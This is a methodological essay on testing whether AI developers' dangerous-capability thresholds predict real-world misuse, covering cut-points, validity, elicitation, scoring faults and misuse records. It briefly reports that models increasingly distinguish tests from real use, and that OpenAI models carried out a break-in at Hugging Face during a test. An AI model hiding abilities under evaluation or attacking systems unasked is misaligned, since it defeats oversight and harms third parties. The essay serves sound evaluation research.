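# Do dangerous-capability thresholds predict real-world misuse? How to test the claim

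## What a capability threshold claims, and what it means to validate it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or producing a dangerous virus. AI developers run these tests on new models, usually before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. Many developers have also published policies for acting on the results. Each policy contains capability thresholds, which describe in words the level of ability at which the developer will add safeguards such as refusal training, filters, account monitoring and limits on who gets access. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* web page dates the first version of the company's policy to May 2024 and version 3.1 to April 2026. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio,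 Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025.

These policies assume that people do more harm with models above the threshold than with models below it, which is a testable claim. Misuse here means harm or attempted harm by a person who deliberately uses a model for it. This excludes acts that no user asked for, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test. Misuse does happen, and some of it leaves records, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the link between evaluation results and real-world harm as a problem the field has to solve, partly because real tasks have fuzzy goals and outcomes that are hard to measure.

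### From task suite to decision

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind goes from a concern about misuse to a decision about a model. Analysts start with threat modelling, asking who might cause severe harm, how, and what an AI model would contribute. They use the answers to derive a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm beyond what their existing tools allow.

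That definition depends heavily on the comparison with existing tools. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this with uranium enrichment. A model may explain enrichment perfectly well, but it does not supply centrifuges or fissile material. The same answer could matter a good deal to a state that already has both. So a capability is dangerous only relative to a particular actor and path to harm.

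A threshold in this form is too vague to test. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that "meaningfully" raises an amateur's ability to do severe harm by helping them build a bioweapon. Somebody has to decide how much is meaningful and which weapons count. Evaluators also can't ethically test the harmful activity itself, so they write proxy tasks that stand in for it. They can ask multiple-choice questions, have experts grade free-form answers, have the model work on parts of an attack with software tools, or run a trial in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help. For its cyber tests, Google DeepMind (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts in 20 countries to use AI in cyberattacks. It sorted them into seven typical kinds of attack, looked for the stages where AI could cut an attacker's costs most, and built a suite of 50 challenges.

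Running a model on the suite yields a score, such as the share of tasks it solves. Shah and colleagues want evaluators to first draw out the model's best performance, using about as much extra training, prompting and computing power as a motivated attacker would. They also want the test run on a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer would score low even if it could do the tasks, and an attacker who stole the model could remove the safeguards.

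Next comes the step that makes the threshold testable. The developer maps it to "some concrete, measurable score", in the words of Shah and colleagues. That score is the cut-point, and a model at or above it is flagged. Evaluators cannot test continuously, so developers often set the cut-point some distance below the threshold proper, with a safety buffer that they reckon in computing power or in months. A flag may then mean only that a model is getting close. ConductAtlas, a site that comments on AI companies' documents, quotes a case from Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro: the model reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but fell short of the uplift that the critical level requires, and Google kept its mitigations in place. (Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task, or a stand-in for one, with a model than without it.)

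Companies respond differently when a model is flagged. Google DeepMind's response plans focus on security measures against model theft and on deployment measures such as safety training and misuse detection. If a model falls below the cut-point, the developer concludes that no extra measures against misuse are needed.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Developers use a cut-point to support two quite different conclusions, and it is easy to run them together.

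Ruling out a model means concluding that it cannot add much to misuse because it falls below the cut-point. Shah and colleagues call this the typical use of their evaluations. It supports what they call an inability safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm. Ruling out a model implies a prediction that people will do little or no harm with it that they could not have done without it. The prediction fails when people misuse a model that fell below the cut-point, which is a false negative.

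Ruling in means concluding that a model above the cut-point needs safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 companies, describes thresholds in this sense, as points where a capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. The prediction is that flagged models, if released without safeguards, would lead to more or worse misuse than unflagged ones. False positives, which are flagged models that nobody would have misused, count against this prediction. Safeguarding them costs the developer money and makes the models less useful to legitimate users.

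Lowering the cut-point clears fewer dangerous models but raises more false alarms. SecureBio, which builds such tests, argues in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that wrongly clearing a model is much worse than a false alarm in biology. A developer who agrees will set the cut-point low and accept many false alarms, so it would be unfair to fault the test if only a modest share of the models it flagged were dangerous. But a developer who must delay a release or lock down a model will want stronger evidence than a high score on a test of biology knowledge.

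*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay from 2024, argues that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. It considers a series of increasingly demanding biology tests. A model that recalls obscure facts may not be able to fix a failing lab procedure, and one that can fix an expert's procedure may not be able to coach a beginner who cannot yet use a pipette and does not know what to ask. At every level, a sceptic can still reasonably doubt that a model that passes is dangerous. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reach much the same conclusion about the tests of eight AI companies, finding low scores reassuring and high scores highly ambiguous.

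Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, seem to hold the opposite view. They think a success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure proves little because better methods may draw out an ability the evaluators missed. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 5% in the original evaluation on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and prompting, it scored 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

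The two positions are compatible because they concern different steps of the argument. Barnett and Thiergart address the step from test results to ability, where a model's success is strong evidence that it has the ability, but its failure is weak evidence that it doesn't. The essay addresses the step from ability to harm, where a missing prerequisite is reassuring but one more acquired skill is not conclusive. Together, they imply that both uses of a threshold have a weakness. Ruling out a dangerous capability depends on evaluators having tried at least as hard as an attacker would to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle for misuse, since only abilities that humans can draw out matter, but they doubt that current evaluations achieve it. Ruling out a capability has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test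 from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet, in general, rule out a given harmful capability.

Developers have recently acted without reaching either conclusion. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's reason, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Bengio and colleagues say that several companies added safeguards that year because testing could not rule out that their models might give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Such decisions are harder to check later, because the model counts as flagged even though the developer claimed only to be unsure about it. A year without misuse would not show that the developer was wrong.

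### Three kinds of validity

Validating a threshold means gathering evidence that it supports the conclusions people draw from it. The vocabulary comes from psychological testing. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, and notes that later theorists treat every kind of validity as part of construct validity. It helps to separate three questions about thresholds, because a test can do well on one and badly on another.

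Content validity is the extent to which the tasks cover the threat. Google DeepMind tried to achieve it for cyberattacks by studying 12,000 attack attempts. It is harder to achieve for biology. Ho and Berg point out that biology tests mostly leave out skills learned only through hands-on work, as well as the task of getting into a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed. They suspect that sceptics overrate the importance of hands-on skills at least somewhat, and add that plenty of people already have access to a laboratory. Still, they think fully answering the sceptics would require physical trials.

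A test has construct validity if its score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In ProtocolQA, a biology test, the model has to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. A score can also overstate a model's ability if the answers leaked into its training data, or understate it if the test requires a strict answer format.

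For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standardised tests for language models) from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Most of these benchmarks don't concern weapons or hacking, so the figures describe general practice in the field that dangerous-capability testing grew out of, not the quality of any particular safety test.

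*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines predictive validity for AI evaluation as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. For a capability threshold, the outcome to predict is misuse. Evidence of predictive validity is the scarcest kind. SecureBio, which defends evaluations as the best cheap evidence available, concedes that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of a neighbouring risk, excludes the broader category, criterion validity, on the grounds that there is no established gold standard to compare the tests with. Predictions of misuse are somewhat easier to check, because they can be compared with documented cases, though these are patchy.

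A test could cover every stage of an attack and measure the ability perfectly but still fail to predict misuse, for instance if the people with bad intentions all use a cheaper model. Conversely, a trivia quiz might predict misuse rather well, but only because the models that do best on it are the newest and have the most users. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a test works for the reason its builders give.

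### Can misuse counts refute a threshold?

A defender of thresholds may object to testing them against records of misuse, on the grounds that an empty record cannot refute a threshold. Shah and colleagues define a threshold by what access to a model would enable someone to do, and an ability can exist without anybody using it, just as a dose of poison can be lethal even if no one swallows it.

Defenders also have practical reasons. Shah and colleagues say that developers cannot wait for severe harms to happen before deciding what to do. SecureBio warns that waiting for certainty could allow a catastrophe and might still not provide certainty. It guesses that the first offenders will be people who could almost have managed without AI, which would make it very hard to prove that AI made the difference.

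If nobody commits a mass-casualty attack with any of ten flagged models in a year, we learn almost nothing, because such attacks are extremely rare anyway. Developers could in theory avoid this difficulty by defining thresholds directly as an unacceptable likelihood and severity of harm. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, considers this option and finds it hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* also describes its own estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there is little historical data. Since risk is so hard to estimate, developers use capability as a stand-in for it.

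But this objection goes too far, because a proxy has to track the thing it stands in for. Safeguards have downsides, so a developer who adds them at one capability level, rather than a lower or higher one, must believe that the expected harm differs across that threshold. "Could cause severe harm" therefore implies at least one prediction that could turn out to be false, which is that among people who want to do harm and have access and time, more will succeed with a model above the threshold than with one below it.

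Suppose that for years criminals had free access to models above and below a threshold, with no safeguards on any of them, and did equal harm with each group. Nobody would then have a reason to act when a model crossed the threshold, because crossing it would have no relation to later harm. Pointing out that the flagged models could be misused would not justify the threshold, since the other models could be misused too.

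The value of a misuse count as evidence therefore depends on how many people were attempting misuse. Where attempts are common, as with fraud and hacking, it would seriously weaken the case for a threshold if flagged and unflagged models persistently showed no difference in misuse. For pandemic weapons, the record will probably never be long enough to settle the question, so the case for those thresholds has to rest on indirect evidence.

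### Counting hits and misses

In an invented example of a direct check, 40 AI models all take the same evaluation. Researchers fix a cut-point, follow every model for 12 months after release, and note which ones have documented misuse, meaning misuse that someone detected, attributed to a particular model and recorded. The cut-point flags 14 models.

| | Documented misuse | No documented misuse | Total |
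|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (at or above the cut-point) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Unflagged (below the cut-point) | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The eight flagged models without documented misuse are false positives, and the two unflagged models with documented misuse are false negatives. The table's counts are enough to calculate five standard measures.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
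|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all models with documented misuse | 8 / 40 | 20% |
| Sensitivity | Share of misused models that the cut-point flagged | 6 / 8 | 75% |
| Specificity | Share of models not misused that it left unflagged | 24 / 32 | 75% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged models with later misuse | 6 / 14 | 43% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged models without later misuse | 24 / 26 | 92% |

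Someone who wants to rule models out will look at the NPV first. It is 92%, which is 12 percentage points better than clearing all 40 models without testing them, since 80% had no documented misuse. The cut-point also missed two of the eight misused models. Whether this is tolerable depends on what people did with those two, and the table counts a phishing email and a biological attack equally.

The PPV matters most for ruling in. Of the 14 models the cut-point flagged, six had documented misuse, whereas 14 models picked at random would have included about three. Some of the eight apparent false alarms might also be models whose safeguards worked.

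Neither predictive value carries over to a set of models with a different base rate of misuse. If misuse were rarer, the PPV would fall even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works out this problem for the tools that American courts use to predict violence.

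## Fixing the score and the cut-point before looking at outcomes

The calculations for the 40 invented models assume that every model has a score on the same scale, and that the researchers fixed the cut-point before they knew which models people had misused. Both are hard to achieve with real models. Developers test with different tools and amounts of effort, they rewrite their thresholds, and few publish a number that a model has to reach. A researcher who fills these gaps after reading the misuse records can easily make the test look better or worse than it is.

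*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues for settling the threshold early for a more practical reason, which is that disagreements while experts are designing a test do far less damage than disputes over a finished result. The paper recommends a threshold that is convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the same results agree on whether the model has crossed it.

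### The wording of the thresholds

Much of the published wording falls well short of that last requirement. The table paraphrases three companies' thresholds. The cyber entries follow *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), and the weapons entries follow METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company and policy version | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
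|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, version 2, "Critical" | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writes working exploits without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
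| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | No threshold yet; the policy names the concern and defers the decision | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them |

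These texts change often enough that a study needs the version in force on each model's release date. Google DeepMind has since replaced version 3.0. Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the cyber category, so no Anthropic model can cross a cyber threshold under that version, however high it scores. The company still tests for cyber capabilities, according to Anterola and colleagues.

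OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. That month it also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is geared to new legal requirements and has its own risk tiers. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the older framework.

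OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes how much harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but they note that a model could cross the first without crossing the second. A model might do this by automating attacks that criminals could already buy cheaply as a service.

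None of the wording in the table includes a score. METR found that xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the 12 companies it compared. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. (The grades cover what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.)

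Companies therefore convert written thresholds into scores internally, often using proprietary tests that outsiders can't check. They usually make the final decision by judging many results together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage of development, with an internal advisory group that may review the company's determinations and a board committee that may oversee them. A researcher can record such a decision but can't recompute it from one published score.

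Some companies also treat a threshold as crossed because they can't rule out that the model has crossed it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A model's status can change quickly in such cases. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model "may meet" the Critical cyber threshold. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company believed Astra did meet it. A dataset that closed between those dates and allowed only "crossed" or "not crossed" would have had no clear place for Astra.

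It is better to have a third option, "not ruled out", and run the analysis twice, counting these models as flagged the first time and unflagged the second. If the results differ much, the threshold's apparent accuracy depends on how companies handle doubt.

### Where a cut-point comes from

Researchers who want a numerical cut-point need a source other than the misuse records, and human skill is the most intuitive one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how evaluators use it in biology. They conclude that a key technical task remains an obstacle if a novice with the model's help still performs well below expert level on it. A cut-point at expert level is easy to understand and doesn't change whenever a new model comes out.

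However, it assumes that danger begins near expert level, and an attacker may need less skill. The experts' results also depend on how much time they had, whether they could look things up, and what incentive they had to do well. The evaluators may also have chosen the wrong obstacle, since a model that is bad at thinking up new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

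Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* starts from task difficulty instead. Evaluators sort tasks into difficulty levels, run each one several times and plot the model's success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks at level 1, 60% at level 2, 25% at level 3 and 4% at level 4. If we draw straight lines between these points, the curve crosses 10% at about level 3.7. With a preset rate of 50%, the same results would put the model at about level 2.3.

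A low success rate makes sense as the cut-point when attackers can keep trying. With a 10% chance per attempt, 22 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. A low cut-point makes less sense when the first failure would alert the victim.

This method gives a more informative score than a plain average, but threat modelling still has to determine which level is dangerous. Irregular adds that several combinations of skills can usually produce the same threat, and that a model is dangerous if it has every skill in any one of them. A model that can only write deceptive emails cannot attack a large corporate network by itself, but the risk is much higher if it can also exploit software flaws and move between machines, even at a basic level. An average over all these skills would not show this difference, so it may be better to record whether the model has at least one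 complete combination.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes fewer resources. If the new model scores consistently below one that the developer already considers safe without safeguards, the developer can treat it as safe without them too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this gets less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark may reflect a real increase in dangerous capability. Benchmarks can also miss new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer. In a validation study, the comparison is also circular if the developer considers the earlier model safe because nobody misused it, since the cut-point is then based on the outcome it is supposed to predict.

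The most principled option may be to start from a tolerated amount of harm and work back to the capability that would produce it. Anterola and colleagues try this because it would let outsiders compare companies in a common unit. But they describe the values in their cyber model as their own illustrative assumptions, and they find too little evidence on biology to support any number. The low grades from Stelling and colleagues also suggest that few companies have specified how much harm they would tolerate.

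In a validation study, I expect critics would find a difficulty level or an expert baseline easiest to inspect, because neither requires an estimate of harm or a verdict on an earlier release. Gekker and colleagues give a concrete example of such a threshold, in which a decision-maker worries that software developers at power plants or similar sites could use AI to attack those sites from inside. The model's general programming skill is irrelevant because the developers can already program. Gekker and colleagues suggest testing whether the model can generate malicious code that moves from machine to machine inside the network and has a high probability of evading standard security software.

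### Why two scores may not be comparable

A single number for every model would make the researcher's task much simpler, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, the company wants to base shared capability limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from internal code.

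Scores on dangerous-capability tests depend partly on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Better tools and prompting can raise a score a great deal, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. If evaluators spent a day on each older model and a month on each newer one, the newer models would score higher partly because of the extra effort. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because users often find better techniques soon after a release.

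Safeguards also distort scores, whether through refusals by the model or filtering by the service around it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, distinguished the two in tests of 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology. Silent filtering reached 78.6% in the most extreme case.

The right cut-point also depends on who scores the answers. Jin and colleagues had an AI judge and three human experts rate how usable the harmful answers were on a 100-point scale, and the AI judge's scores were 18.4 points higher on average. If evaluators set a cut-point of 60 from expert ratings and then switched to the AI judge, they would flag answers that the experts would score at about 42. The judge's ranking agreed moderately well with the experts' (a correlation of 0.63), so Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models.

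In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (September 2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues studied how much the testing procedure alone can change a score. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They audited every step from choosing the questions to averaging the results, changing one setting at a time where possible, and found 15 recurring faults.

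| Setting changed | Model and benchmark | Score with first setting | Score with second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum answer length: 5 or 16 tokens (pieces of text) | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Answer must match exactly, or only at the start | Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Percentage of readable answers, or of all answers | Gemma-4, a CTI-Bench task | 100.0% | 0.2% |
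| Mark the written answer, or compare the options' probabilities | Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Mark the written answer, or compare the options' probabilities | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 85.9% | 59.2% |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the cloud service rejected any request for fewer than 16 tokens. The model never answered, and its few points came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the correct answers. Gemma-4's perfect score came from two readable answers out of 1,000. On RedSage-Bench, the marking method determines whether Gemma-4 or Qwen3.6 looks more capable.

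These are extreme cases, and a careful evaluator would notice a model that had answered nothing. Typical effects could be far smaller. Among affected models, the median difference was 1.3 points between ways of extracting the answer and 2.8 points between written answers and probabilities. A difference of that size can still move a model's score past a nearby cut-point.

Using only the models' rankings doesn't avoid the problem. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On one benchmark, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Most of the tasks test knowledge or analysis rather than live attacks, and Berriche and colleagues did not check whether their findings extend to other fields.

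Two tests with similar names may also measure quite different things. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) compared four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model must say whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

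The reason is R-Judge's main metric, F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is 0.690. F1 does not directly count safe records that the model correctly identifies.

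Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models on it, but was the worst of them at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing from failing, so a model can look safe because it can't do the task. These benchmarks test safe behaviour rather than dangerous capability, but a capability test with safeguards left on would have the same problem.

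Wang and colleagues also show that a small set of models can give a misleading correlation. Across their first seven models, the two benchmarks seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Once the best models all score close to 100% on a test, it can no longer rank them, and developers replace it with a harder one. But 70% on the new test is not comparable with 70% on the old one. Researchers can rerun older models on the new tasks, or keep some tasks in both versions to link the scales. If neither is possible, they should analyse the models scored on each test separately.

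### When a score is only a lower bound

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a mathematical model of what happens when tests miss abilities. It places danger on a single scale. Tests aimed above an AI model's true level always fail, while those at or below it succeed only some of the time. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds, so it can fall below the true level but never exceed it.

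Suppose the true capability level is a distance d above the threshold. To detect the crossing, evaluators need at least one success in that stretch of the scale. The chance of success depends on the test sensitivity r, which describes how well tests cover each part of the scale. In a very thin slice of the stretch, the chance of missing the ability is 1 − r × (slice width). If r is constant, multiplying these chances over all the slices gives exp(−r × d), so the chance of detecting the crossing is 1 − exp(−r × d).

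With r = 1, evaluators have no chance of detecting a model exactly at the threshold, a 63% chance of detecting one that is one unit above it, and a 90% chance at 2.3 units. With r = 0.5, the chance at one unit falls to 39%. A cut-point at the threshold will therefore miss many models that have just crossed it.

Setting the cut-point lower helps offset underestimates of capability. If r is constant, the estimate for a model well up the scale is too low by about 1/r on average, which suggests lowering the cut-point by roughly that amount. In practice, nobody knows r precisely, and it probably varies along the scale. If new models reach a level for which few tests exist, the underestimate grows and the strongest models may get similar scores. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

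The model leaves out false successes. Leaked answers can inflate a score, and so can a marking rule like the one that gave Gemma-4 100% for two answers. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability only if its successes are genuine.

In the 40-model example, the cut-point missed two models that people later misused. Better elicitation might show that one of them was above the threshold all along, which would suggest that the measurement was wrong rather than the threshold. But the researchers would have to retest all 40 models with the same effort. Retesting only the two misses could raise the test's apparent sensitivity while missing similar errors in the other models.

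### What to record for each model

A study can apply one cut-point to every model to test whether the score predicts misuse. It can instead apply the cut-point each developer had in force at the time, to test whether the developers' decisions predicted misuse. Researchers can do both if they record enough about each model.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Dates | When the evaluators ran the test, when the developer released the model, and any later retest |
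| Version | The exact model tested, and whether it is the one the public received |
| Safeguards | On or off, with the model's own refusals separate from the service's filters |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, extra training, number of attempts, token budget and staff time |
| Test procedure | Version of the task set, marking rule, human or AI judge, and treatment of unreadable answers |
| Score | The result, its scale and the share of unreadable answers |
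| Uncertainty | The range across repeated runs and samples of tasks, with a note on abilities the evaluators may have missed |
| Cut-point in force | The policy version, its wording and any numerical value on the release date |
| Status | Ruled out, judged crossed or not ruled out, and who decided |

Published documents will often leave gaps. Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings in their eight benchmarks from the documentation alone. They recommend storing the models' raw answers, which lets researchers correct a marking error without running the models again. Any correction should apply to every model, and the people making it should not know which models had documented misuse. The researchers then date and lock the table before they open the misuse records.

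## Defining and counting misuse

After fixing a study's scores, researchers still have to decide what counts as misuse. In the 40-model example, eight models had documented misuse, but the example doesn't specify whether a failed phishing attempt counted or how long the researchers waited for cases to surface. Changing either rule could turn some false alarms into hits, or some hits into false alarms. Researchers therefore need to set both rules before they see which models the cases involve.

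### What to count

Counting attempts as well as completed harm gives a study more cases, but an attempt can reveal more about the user than about the model. If someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium and it refuses, we learn that the person wanted help but not whether the model could have given it. Famous models will also attract more of these requests, whatever their abilities. A threshold implies that people with a more capable model will succeed more often. To test that more directly, researchers can record how far each case went: whether the model gave relevant help, whether the person acted on it, and whether anyone came to harm. They can then count only the cases that reached a chosen stage, such as the person acting on the help.

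Researchers can take a severity cutoff from existing law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers risks that an AI model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, make nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might first happen. Casper says in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that they took their severity cutoff from laws of this kind.

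Small differences in wording can determine whether an event counts. A California Assembly analysis of the bill shortens the threshold to 50 deaths or $1 billion, which leaves out serious injuries. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes an accident at an Amazon warehouse where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. Some 54 workers needed treatment, and 24 of them went to hospital. The accident wasn't misuse, but it shows how the definition of an injury affects the count, which is above 50 only if it includes workers treated outside hospital.

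A severity cutoff this high also leaves very few cases to count. Casper says there has been no major biological or chemical incident so far. A lower cutoff would include more cases, but it would group a stolen password with an attack on a hospital. It is better to record deaths, injuries and financial losses separately for each case, and to choose the cutoffs for the analysis in advance.

Researchers also have to decide whether misuse includes any case where the offender used AI, or only those where the AI made a difference. SB 53 sets the stricter standard by requiring that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. It also excludes information that people can find in much the same form outside AI models. Casper mentions an attack in India in which someone consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin. This shows that AI was used, but to show that it made a difference, we would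 need to know what the attackers learned from the models, whether they could have found it with a search engine, and whether they used any of it. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's counterterrorism centre, gives some reason for doubt in such cases. It argues that many of the feared uses of AI are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated innovations.

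California's exclusion compares the model with sources other than AI, so it doesn't quite fit a test of a cut-point, which separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a fraudster could have written the same emails with an unflagged model, the flagged model's extra ability made no difference, even if no website could have provided the same help. Few case files will have enough evidence to show whether the extra ability mattered. A study can record "AI present" and "AI made a difference" in separate columns, and fill in the second only where there is evidence.

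The follow-up period should start on each model's release date and have the same length for every model. Cases also take time to surface, especially in court, so every model needs the same extra time between the end of its follow-up and the close of the study's records. Suppose a study follows each model for 12 months and closes its records in October 2026. Late cases have had nine months to surface for a model released in January 2025 but only one month for a model released in September 2025, so the older model may look more dangerous for this reason alone.

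The misuse counted should match the capability the evaluation tests. If fraud counted toward a biology score, the test might seem to predict misuse merely because high-scoring models are popular. Likewise, a test of finding software flaws should be checked against break-ins that exploit such flaws, not against phishing emails. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A bombing planned with a model that scored low on biology would be real misuse, but it would not be a failure of the biology test.

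### Where the cases come from

The available sources record quite different things.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near-harms, mostly from press coverage | Cases that no one reported or submitted |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Events in which AI caused harm or infringed human rights | Foiled attempts, if editors apply the definition literally |
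| Developers' threat reports | Cases that a company found among its own users and chose to publish | Undetected cases, and use of downloaded copies |
| Account bans | Accounts that a company closed for breaking its rules | What the users did with the model's help, if anything |
| Civil lawsuits | Harms that someone alleges and has a legal basis to sue over | Crimes, and harms with nobody to sue |
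| Police and criminal court records | Offences, with suspects and evidence | Unsolved cases, and often the exact model |
| Reports under SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | Nearly all misuse below the statutory line |

The AI Incident Database is public, and anyone can submit to it. Russo and colleagues worked with 815 of its incidents and the 3,805 reports about them. Counting reports instead of incidents would give nearly five times as many cases, and the most newsworthy incidents would dominate the count. Editors decide by hand which reports belong to the same incident, and Russo and colleagues warn that this subjective judgement can make the results inconsistent.

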